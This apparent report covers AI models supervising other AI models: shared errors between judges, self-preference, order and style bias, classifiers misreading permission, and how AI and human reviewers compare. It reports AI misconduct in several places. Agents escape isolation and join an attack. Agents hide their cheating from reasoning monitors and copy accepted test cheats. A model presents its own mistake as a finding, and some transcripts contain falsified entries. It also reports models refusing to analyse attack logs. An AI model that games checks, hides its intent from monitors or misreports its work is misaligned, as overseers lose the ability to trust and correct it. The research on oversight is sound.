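If the deployed model makes an error on 10% of items, and the supervisor independently misses 10% of those errors, then 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of items have an undetected error.

Now suppose half of the errors are shared, and the supervisor always misses them. These make up 5% of all items. The supervisor still misses a tenth of the other errors, which adds 0.5%, so in total it misses errors on 5.5% of items.

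In general, if the deployed model's error rate is *e*, the share of its errors that the supervisor also makes is *q*, and the supervisor's miss rate on the other errors is *m*, the escape rate is

*e* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *m*].

Here is what that means for four possible supervisors when 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors.

| Supervisor | Shared errors | Misses among other errors | Errors that escape |
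|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 10% | 10 |
| Same strength, with shared errors | 50 | 10% | 55 |
| Stronger, with shared errors | 50 | 2% | 51 |
| Weaker but independent | None | 30% | 30 |

Making the supervisor stronger barely helps if it still shares the same errors with the deployed model. In this example, the weaker, independent supervisor does better than the strong one, even though it misses fifteen times as large a share of the other errors. The strong one would be the better choice if it shared less than about 29% of the deployed model's errors.

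If the customer-reply company's supervisor shared half of the deployed model's errors, it would miss 1,100 of the 2,000 bad replies each day instead of 200. The company might not notice this if it tested the supervisor on planted mistakes or on another model's replies, because a supervisor that misses 10% of errors in such a test could miss 55% of the deployed model's errors. A miss rate measured on the deployed model's actual errors already includes the shared ones.

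### How often are models wrong together?

Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a set of job applications. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer on leaderboard questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, whose questions usually have more options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

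These figures measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not the share of all their errors that they have in common. A supervisor that works out the answer for itself will approve a wrong answer only if it arrives at the same one. Suppose the supervisor also fails on 40% of the questions that the deployed model gets wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the supervisor approves 24% of the deployed model's errors. If their wrong answers matched only as often as expected by chance on HELM, it would approve about 13%.

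More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. On HELM, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the accuracy effect was about 5 points, while a shared developer added 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6. A more accurate supervisor also makes fewer errors, so the total number of shared errors can fall even as the remaining errors become more alike.

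A different developer's name doesn't guarantee a different model, either. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The corrected measure is

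(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where the observed agreement takes account of the probabilities that the models give to each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes were.

This similarity also affected how models judged one another. Nine models marked free-text answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored only 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

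All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65. It was lower for the larger judges in the Qwen and Llama families, but not in the Gemma family. A stronger judge may therefore favour similar models less, but the bias remained in every family tested.

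### Newer judges still repeat one another's mistakes

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the two studies. In 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the mistakes of current models overlap strongly. They compared JEV with three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on human-rated essays, chatbot conversations and other material. One might expect JEV to make different mistakes from the LLM judges, because it returns only probabilities while they reason before answering.

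The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of ratings, 84 errors in all, and looked at the other judges' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that independent judges would have repeated it about 50% of the time, based on how often each LLM judge gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human rating.

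More reasoning didn't help, and neither did the higher-priced models from the same three developers, which repeated 94.8% of the errors. For Google and DeepSeek, the higher-priced model was also older, and the tests didn't include any developer's flagship. The LLM judges had somewhat less in common with another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, repeating 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

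Some of these answers may count as errors only because the human raters disagreed. In the sets where several people rated each item, the raters disagreed on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors. If three people rate an essay 3, 3 and 5, the average rounds to 4, so a judge that answers 3 is marked wrong even though two of the three raters gave the same score. But the judges also made the same errors as one another on items where the raters were unanimous, so rater disagreement doesn't explain all the shared errors.

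Judges may share some errors because their instructions are incomplete. On one set of learners' essays, 36% of human ratings were at the top two levels of the scale, compared with at most about 4% for JEV and each of the LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, every judge working from those criteria would be too strict in the same way, whoever built it.

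### Why some cascades gain so little

A cascade can beat its fallback judge only on cases that the first judge settles correctly and the fallback would get wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades with JEV as the first judge. For each set of ratings on an ordered scale, they found at most 14 such cases in the best cascade. That is why none of their cascades beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen after seeing the answers. When the fallback was one of the higher-priced models, the best cascade beat the best judge at either price by 1.7 points.

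This is compatible with the earlier JudgeBench result, although the two seem to conflict. The cascade of JEV and GPT-6 raised accuracy from JEV's 81% to 92%, but GPT-6 alone scored 93%. On difficult problems, too, the cascade only matched GPT-6.

But the fallback was far more useful on JudgeBench. JEV got about 50 of the 270 pairs wrong, while the cascade got only 21 wrong. The problems have definite answers that a stronger model can work out, so GPT-6 was right on many of the pairs that JEV got wrong. But when a judge rates an essay's grammar on a five-point scale, extra reasoning ability doesn't help it work out where people draw the line between a 3 and a 4.

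A company should therefore expect a strong fallback to correct mistakes in calculation or reasoning, but to help much less when the first judge's mistakes come from unclear criteria. In either case a cascade can save money, because the LLM judges in the main tests by Rao and Callison-Burch cost 29 to 325 times as much as JEV.

### Do models favour their own work?

A model that judges its own output may also show self-preference, a tendency to rate that output above equally good or better work by others.

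Researchers have often done a poor job of measuring how much AI judges favor their own answers. A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this explained much of the apparent bias. Harmful bias remained mainly on questions the judge itself had answered wrongly.

Even on those questions, the judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell right from wrong, not because it favours itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours its own work, it should choose the replacement less often than it chose its own answer. In 37,448 comparisons, judges chose the replacements nearly as often, and only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference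 remained.

The remaining difference varied greatly between models. In one test on multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average was 62% and the difference was 19.3 points. In the Qwen family, the difference grew steadily with model size, starting at 2.8 points for the smallest model tested.

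The largest Qwen model was more biased on the questions it got wrong, but that doesn't make the smallest a better judge of its own work. The smallest had 173 wrong answers in this test and the largest only 50. Multiplying these counts by the average probabilities suggests that the smallest would have chosen about 93 of its own wrong answers and the largest about 31.

Other evidence also suggests that strength won't solve the problem:

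- Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, reports that stronger models are better judges overall but that their accuracy drops more when their own answer is wrong.
- Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.
- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that judge descriptions of images, found self-preference in every model in its main tests. Nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen models also showed a preference for the relative's output.

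Some models overrate their own answers, and others underrate them. In comparisons on one set of chatbot questions, *UDA* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. A company that uses the same model to produce and check outputs would have to measure that model's bias.

The research group Epoch AI has tested recent models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November results met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. If a model approved its own substandard work, the cause could be self-preference or poor judgement of quality. A supervisor from another developer could help with self-preference, but poor judgement calls for a supervisor that is better at assessing quality.

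In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A second copy of GPT-6 Astra might have accepted that explanation, but a simple check for runs that hit the limit would have exposed the mistake.

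### Many coding products review themselves

Self-review is already common in software. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million public pull requests by AI coding agents up to April 2026. They found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or about 9%. In 84% of these cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it, and 18% had a review from a different product. (A few had both.)

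The share differs sharply between products.

| Product that wrote the code | Pull requests with an AI review | Share reviewed by the same product |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 173,957 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 68,848 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 4,982 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 2,052 | 0.5% |

These figures probably reflect how companies package their products more than anyone's view of independent review. They also don't measure how often a model reviews its own work, because one product can run several models and different products can run the same one. People may also have reviewed many of the pull requests, which the data wouldn't show.

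There is also no evidence that the products simply approve their own code. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those from other products. But the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no record of the actual bugs. A reviewer can leave many comments and still miss the kinds of errors that both it and the writer tend to make.

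### How to make a supervisor more independent

The simplest remedy is to use another developer's model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that a checker from another model family often helps more than the same model or a close relative, and that the benefit shrinks as the two models' solutions become more alike. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own solutions but more useful for checking those of other families. A company that can afford a strong supervisor therefore has more reason to choose one from a different family.

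The benefit may be modest. Three developers, none of which built JEV, made the LLM judges that repeated 96% of JEV's confident errors. Models can also be related through their training data. Perplexity built the Decider on a Qwen model, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that its training code uses labels from a GPT-5.6 model. A teacher that labelled the deployed model's training examples is a poor choice of supervisor for the same reason, even if another company made it.

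If a company must use the same model in both roles, it can disguise who wrote the output by rewording it. Feng found that some kinds of rewording made judges more accurate, although others didn't help. Rewording can reduce a preference for familiar text, but it doesn't correct a wrong refund amount, and the supervisor may still miscalculate the refund when checking it. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict is a less certain remedy. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that this reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results with their control in place, and some Qwen models became more biased.

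A panel of judges helps when their errors are independent. If three supervisors each miss 10% of errors at random and the majority decides, the panel misses only 2.8%. But if all three share half of the deployed model's errors and miss 10% of the rest at random, the panel misses 51.4%, hardly better than the 55% for a single supervisor. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, a typical panel was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Sending a case to a person whenever the panel disagrees doesn't solve this, because the judges agree on the errors they share.

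Tools are more promising because their results don't depend on a model's opinion. A reviewer that can run a code change can see whether it crashes instead of predicting this from the text. Trębacz and colleagues report gains from repository access and code execution without switching models. A shared mistake can still get through if the model decides what to test. A reviewer that misunderstands the task in the same way as the writer may write a test that the wrong code passes.

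The supervisor can also receive information that the deployed model didn't have. OpenAI does this during training, when its automated checks can use extra details about the task instead of having to infer what the developer wanted. The customer-reply company could give its supervisor the order record and the current refund policy. If the deployed model learned from replies written under last year's policy, a cheaper supervisor with the current policy could catch wrong refunds that a stronger one without it might approve.

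That information should come from the company's records. A deployed model's explanation of why a refund is correct is likely to repeat any mistake in its reply, and it could mislead the supervisor. This is one reason Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its own supervisor. The company would also want to give the policy to the deployed model, which would prevent many of the errors. Both models would then depend on the same document, so a mistake in it would reach customers unless a person noticed it.

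## What else makes a supervisor pass bad work?

A supervisor from another developer can still approve a bad reply, even when it works from the current refund policy. Using a stronger model fixes only some of the causes. Polished writing can sway the verdict, and so can a vague instruction that looks like permission. The problem can also be what the company lets the model read, or what the software does when no verdict comes back.

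### Order, length and polish

Many LLM judges used to pick a different winner when they were shown the same two answers in the opposite order. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that this happened on 25% to 50% of pairs in studies from 2024 and 2025. In March and April 2026, they showed 21 judges pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. Each answer came first once, so a judge unaffected by order would choose the first answer about half the time. Seventeen judges were within six percentage points of 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B, the worst, by 19.2.

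Asking the supervisor the same question again doesn't expose this bias. Qwen 3 8B was biased in the same way each time it judged the same pairs, so its verdicts were almost the same.

A supervisor's mistakes can also cancel out, making it look almost unbiased on average. On JudgeBench's difficult pairs, Li and colleagues found that JEV chose the first answer 48% of the time, but reversing the order of the answers changed its verdict on 11.1% of the pairs, compared with 0.9% for GPT-6.

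The usual remedy, averaging over both orders, raised JEV's accuracy by only 0.8 points. A confidence threshold would have provided much of the same benefit, since 92 of JEV's 95 reversals across two benchmarks had a confidence below 0.9. Averaging helps more with a judge that changes its verdict while confident. About half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversals had a confidence of 0.9 or more, and averaging raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.82 to 0.91. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that swapping positions lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on pairs designed to mislead.

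The order of answers matters only when a judge compares them. If the customer-reply company's supervisor reads one finished reply at a time, length and style are the bigger worries.

The evidence on whether an answer's length sways a judge is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between extra length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, but they used a single set of instructions and turned off reasoning in the models that normally reason. *Judging the Judges* separated padding from useful detail. Llama and two other judges preferred answers with padding, Claude leaned towards the shorter answer, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the extra length made the answer complete, every judge chose the longer answer at least 88% of the time. The direction of the bias varies between judges, so a company has to test the one it uses.

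Polished writing is a clearer problem for cheap judges. Li and colleagues used a benchmark that presents the same right and wrong answers in several writing styles. JEV chose correctly 85.4% of the time when both answers had the same style, but only 76.6% when the wrong one was more elaborately written. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. A preference for longer answers doesn't seem to explain JEV's weakness on hard problems, because on JudgeBench pairs of unequal length it chose the longer answer slightly less often than it should have.

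A stronger judge largely fixes this problem. A company that can't afford to use one everywhere could test its supervisor by rewriting some replies it knows are bad, making them more elaborate without changing the facts, and counting how many the supervisor now accepts.

### Taking a vague request as permission

A user tells a coding agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). The agent decides that this requires a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server and can destroy other people's work. The supervisor recognises that the command is dangerous but lets it run because the user asked for a cleanup.

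Auto mode had a 17% miss rate, and Anthropic found this pattern in most of the misses it examined. Sometimes the classifier treated earlier approval of a similar action as consent for the new one.

Making a classifier better at recognising danger won't fix its mistakes about permission, because these are separate tasks. To judge permission, it has to check whether the user agreed to the specific damage involved, and it tends to stop once it finds something that resembles approval.

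Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. People rarely name every command they want run, so a supervisor that required explicit consent for each one would keep blocking work they had plainly requested.

A company can avoid part of the problem by using fixed rules for the most expensive decisions instead of relying on the supervisor's judgement. Suppose a manager's note on an account says "look after this customer", and the deployed model offers a $400 refund. A supervisor might treat the note as permission. A rule that any refund above $100 needs an approval stating the amount would still stop the reply. The rule would also escalate some refunds that the manager did intend, but only where a mistake would do more harm than the interruption.

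### Adopting the agent's point of view

A supervisor that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's excuses. The best-documented case comes from an investigation of a real attack.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what a small team from the nonprofit, which evaluates AI systems, could establish about their behaviour.

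Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Semafor compared the transcripts alone to about 10,000 novels. The team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. Those agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check properly.

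METR found that the AI analysts would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-sounding description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it cited the agent's approval from the message board, which had come from the other agents taking part in the attack, as a reason the first account might have overstated the problem.

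This resembles the mistake over "clean up the PR", except that here the apparent permission didn't come from anyone with the right to give it, or from any person at all. METR doesn't establish why the analysts were so charitable. Part of the reason is probably that a transcript consists largely of the agent's own account of why each step made sense. The analysts may also have shared an outlook with some of the attacking agents, about 5% of which ran on the same model as the analysts, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no specific evidence that an analyst had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

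The analysts also made plainer errors. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. It also says people could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

Better prompts helped somewhat. Withholding the agent's explanations, as Anthropic does with its classifier, is a stronger remedy when the supervisor only has to approve or block a command. But an investigator who wants to know why an agent acted needs to read its reasoning. To serve both purposes, one judge could describe what the agent did from the commands and results alone, while another reads the full transcript, and a person could review the cases where their accounts differ.

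### Seeing only part of the work

Removing misleading information only helps up to a point, because a supervisor can also fail by seeing too little. OpenAI's Auto-review, for example, can't see what the agent does inside the sandbox, so Trębacz and colleagues say it needs to work alongside other monitoring, including monitoring of the agent's reasoning.

A supervisor may also see a command without seeing what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a program again. The agent proposes the routine command "make clean && make". What "make clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the build files, but in another it removes the source code and the project's entire history. A supervisor that reads only the command sees the same text in both cases, so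 even a more capable model could not tell which project it is dealing with.

Their remedy, called Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with outside network access switched off.
2. It records what changed, which sensitive files the command read and which connections it attempted, and condenses this into a report of at most eight kilobytes.
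3. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with hidden harmful behaviour. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. Caper blocked a command in 1% of the safe twins.

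The researchers built this test around the weakness that Caper addresses, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary work. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. Caper can't undo an action that has already left the machine, such as a sent email or a payment, so it cuts off the network during the trial run.

At the customer-reply company, the supervisor might approve a reply that correctly promises a refund of $84.60 while the deployed model instructs the payment system to send $846. The supervisor needs to see the payment instruction as well as the reply, preferably before any money moves, and should get that instruction from the payment system rather than from the deployed model's description. An agent may also try to mislead its supervisor, and METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts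 it examined.

### Refusing to judge

Sometimes a supervisor has all the information it needs but returns no verdict, because models decline some requests on safety grounds and a record of misconduct can look a lot like a request for help with misconduct.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, asked several models to label logs of AI agents that had cheated on tests or hidden their abilities. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept the original wording so they could compare their results with an earlier study.

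Hugging Face had the same trouble after the July attack, when it wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the leading commercial models blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. METR also ran into these safeguards until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

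Before an incident, Hugging Face advises choosing and testing a model that can run in-house. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data from going to an outside provider.

The harm from a supervisor's refusal to judge a reply depends on how the software handles a missing verdict. If it sends every reply that the supervisor hasn't rejected, a refusal counts as approval. The supervisor is most likely to refuse on replies about threats, abuse or self-harm, which the company would least want to send unchecked. It is safer to escalate whenever a verdict is missing. In the cascade that Li and colleagues tested, an invalid answer from the first judge always sends the case to the second. Verdicts can also be missing for reasons other than refusal. In the same study, one of the Qwen models failed to return a valid answer on 174 of 5,172 items, partly because of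 limits on how many requests it could handle.

### Learning what the supervisor accepts

The faults described so far would exist even if the deployed model never changed. They get worse when the company trains the deployed model on the supervisor's scores, or keeps generating drafts until the supervisor passes one. Both processes favour outputs the supervisor scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

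Suppose 2% of the company's drafts are bad, and the supervisor overrates a certain confident tone. It gives its top score to 10% of the bad drafts and only 1% of the good ones, so about 17% of the drafts with the top score are bad. This hardly matters if the company writes one draft per customer, because few drafts get the top score. If it writes 20 drafts and sends the one with the highest score, about 21% of the replies it sends will have the top score. With 200 drafts, 91% will. (This treats the drafts as independent, which probably overstates how much they vary.) The company therefore sends many more of the replies that the supervisor misjudges, even though the supervisor hasn't changed.

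Training can have a similar effect, and can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on coding agents that cheated on their tests. A monitor could detect the cheating by reading the agents' reasoning. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues later found that concealment can arise even when training penalises only a model's final actions, and can carry over to new tasks.

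A low rate of flagged outputs after such training may therefore mean either that the model has stopped misbehaving or that the supervisor no longer detects it. The company can tell which only by using a check that played no part in the training, such as a different judge, hidden tests or people reading a sample of the outputs.

Retries without training carry less risk, because what the deployed model learns is lost when the session ends. But the reason given with each rejection, which helps an honest agent correct its work, also reveals what the supervisor checks for. Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, and they describe the limit on repeated refusals as a way to make such attempts less likely.

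### What one wrong acceptance can lead to

In the cases so far, each bad reply harms one customer. When agents can see one another's accepted work, accepting bad work can also change what the other agents do.

Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade the agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent could cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

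Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of one another's code. An automatic check marked any code that passed the visible tests as accepted, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the correct solutions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

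That comparison is not entirely fair, because the teams where somebody had already cheated may have had problems that made cheating easier. To address this, Vaid's later experiments planted the same cheat in the record and changed only its label. When the cheat was labelled as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When a line was added underneath to show that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied it.

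The effect varied between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs with an accepted cheat in the record.

Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it, went on to cheat. A rejected cheat still shows other agents code that passes the test. The reviewer and the workers were all GPT-5.6 Luna, so the workers committed a violation that the same model could recognise as a reviewer.

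The timing of a warning also mattered. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the cheat was already marked as accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so these rates may not apply to other work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%), but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

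Something similar has happened outside a planned experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents came across the false ones while looking for good techniques. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 of its remaining problems.

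Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. The customer-reply company would need a similar rule if its deployed model used past accepted replies as examples. The model could then copy an invented promise from one approved reply into hundreds of others. The company should add new replies to the example library only after someone has audited them. It should delete any bad examples it finds rather than just label them as wrong, because the model might still copy a labeled example.

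## Is a supervisor model better or worse than a human reviewer?

Supervisor models and the people they replace both make many mistakes. In a direct comparison with 1,053 people, an AI supervisor caught more than six times as many dangerous commands. But those people were clicking through one permission prompt after another. In other studies, where bad requests were more common, people caught a far larger share of them.

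### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test comparing auto mode, Claude Code's supervisor, with manual approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

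Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the disagreements, and the other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 11.6% to 15.8% for people and 86.9% to 90.7% for the classifier. People also added little where the classifier failed. They refused only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands it missed were harder for people too.

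Human testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most likely explanation for the testers' decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

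A decline like this would matter a great deal to the customer-reply company. If a review costs $2 and a bad reply loses $200, review by staff who correct 70% of errors saves money when a reply has more than a 1.4% chance of being wrong. That threshold rises to 5.9% if they correct only 17% of errors, and to 20% if they correct 5%. In one of the earlier examples, 15% of the flagged replies were bad, so staff tired enough to correct only 5% of errors would cost more than they saved. Staff may stay attentive longer when reading customer replies than when approving commands, but the company should measure their catch rate late in a shift as well as at the start.

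### Habitual clicking and careful review

Anthropic was judging its own product, and it published the results a week before it began making auto mode the default. That commercial interest is a reason to repeat the test independently, but a slightly favourable choice of commands could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

More importantly, the testers may not have behaved like developers at work. They weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a destructive command ran, and approving it may have seemed reasonable in a test environment. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so the testers could have been either more or less careful than developers usually are.

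The test also removed real users' advantage of knowing what they meant. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the user knows whether that includes the ones on the shared server. The classifier has to guess, and most of the real misses that Anthropic examined in March happened because it read too much into the user's consent. A clearly dangerous planted command doesn't test this judgement. The classifier caught 89% in the test but may therefore catch a smaller share of borderline actions, and users who understand the task may catch more than the testers' 13.6%.

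Anthropic didn't publish false-alarm rates for this test, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The classifier probably didn't get its result that way, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the March tests.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model does better than a person clicking out of habit, but it doesn't show how a model compares with a careful reviewer. Anthropic made the same distinction in March, when it described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

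### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The tests with planted commands are stronger evidence that people review carelessly. After 50 prompts, testers refused a dangerous command about 5% of the time, barely above the 3% rate at which ordinary users reject prompts of any kind.

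Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they clearly can pay attention. A plan makes this easier because it describes the whole task in ordinary language, and users probably have an opinion about how they want it done. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't evidence that they spot dangers accurately.

Several researchers warn against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users of an agent must both finish their own task and check each step for possible harm. Approving the next prompt moves the task forward immediately, while careful checking delays it. Trębacz and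 colleagues add that some users approve commands because they lack the expertise to understand the consequences.

Because reviewers tire, sending them more cases can also make each review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical supervisors, one that escalates five actions a day and one that escalates five hundred. A person can read five requests carefully, but by the three-hundredth routine request they are likely to approve a malicious one without noticing. A lower threshold for escalation could therefore let more harm through, even though more of the bad actions reach a person.

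Many users respond to the prompts by switching them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files (some reports involved both). For these users, the realistic alternative to a supervisor model is often no review.

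Users can approve an agent's actions automatically and still keep control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That can be sensible when mistakes are easy to reverse, but stepping in is too late once an agent has deleted a database or sent an email.

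### Harm in real sessions

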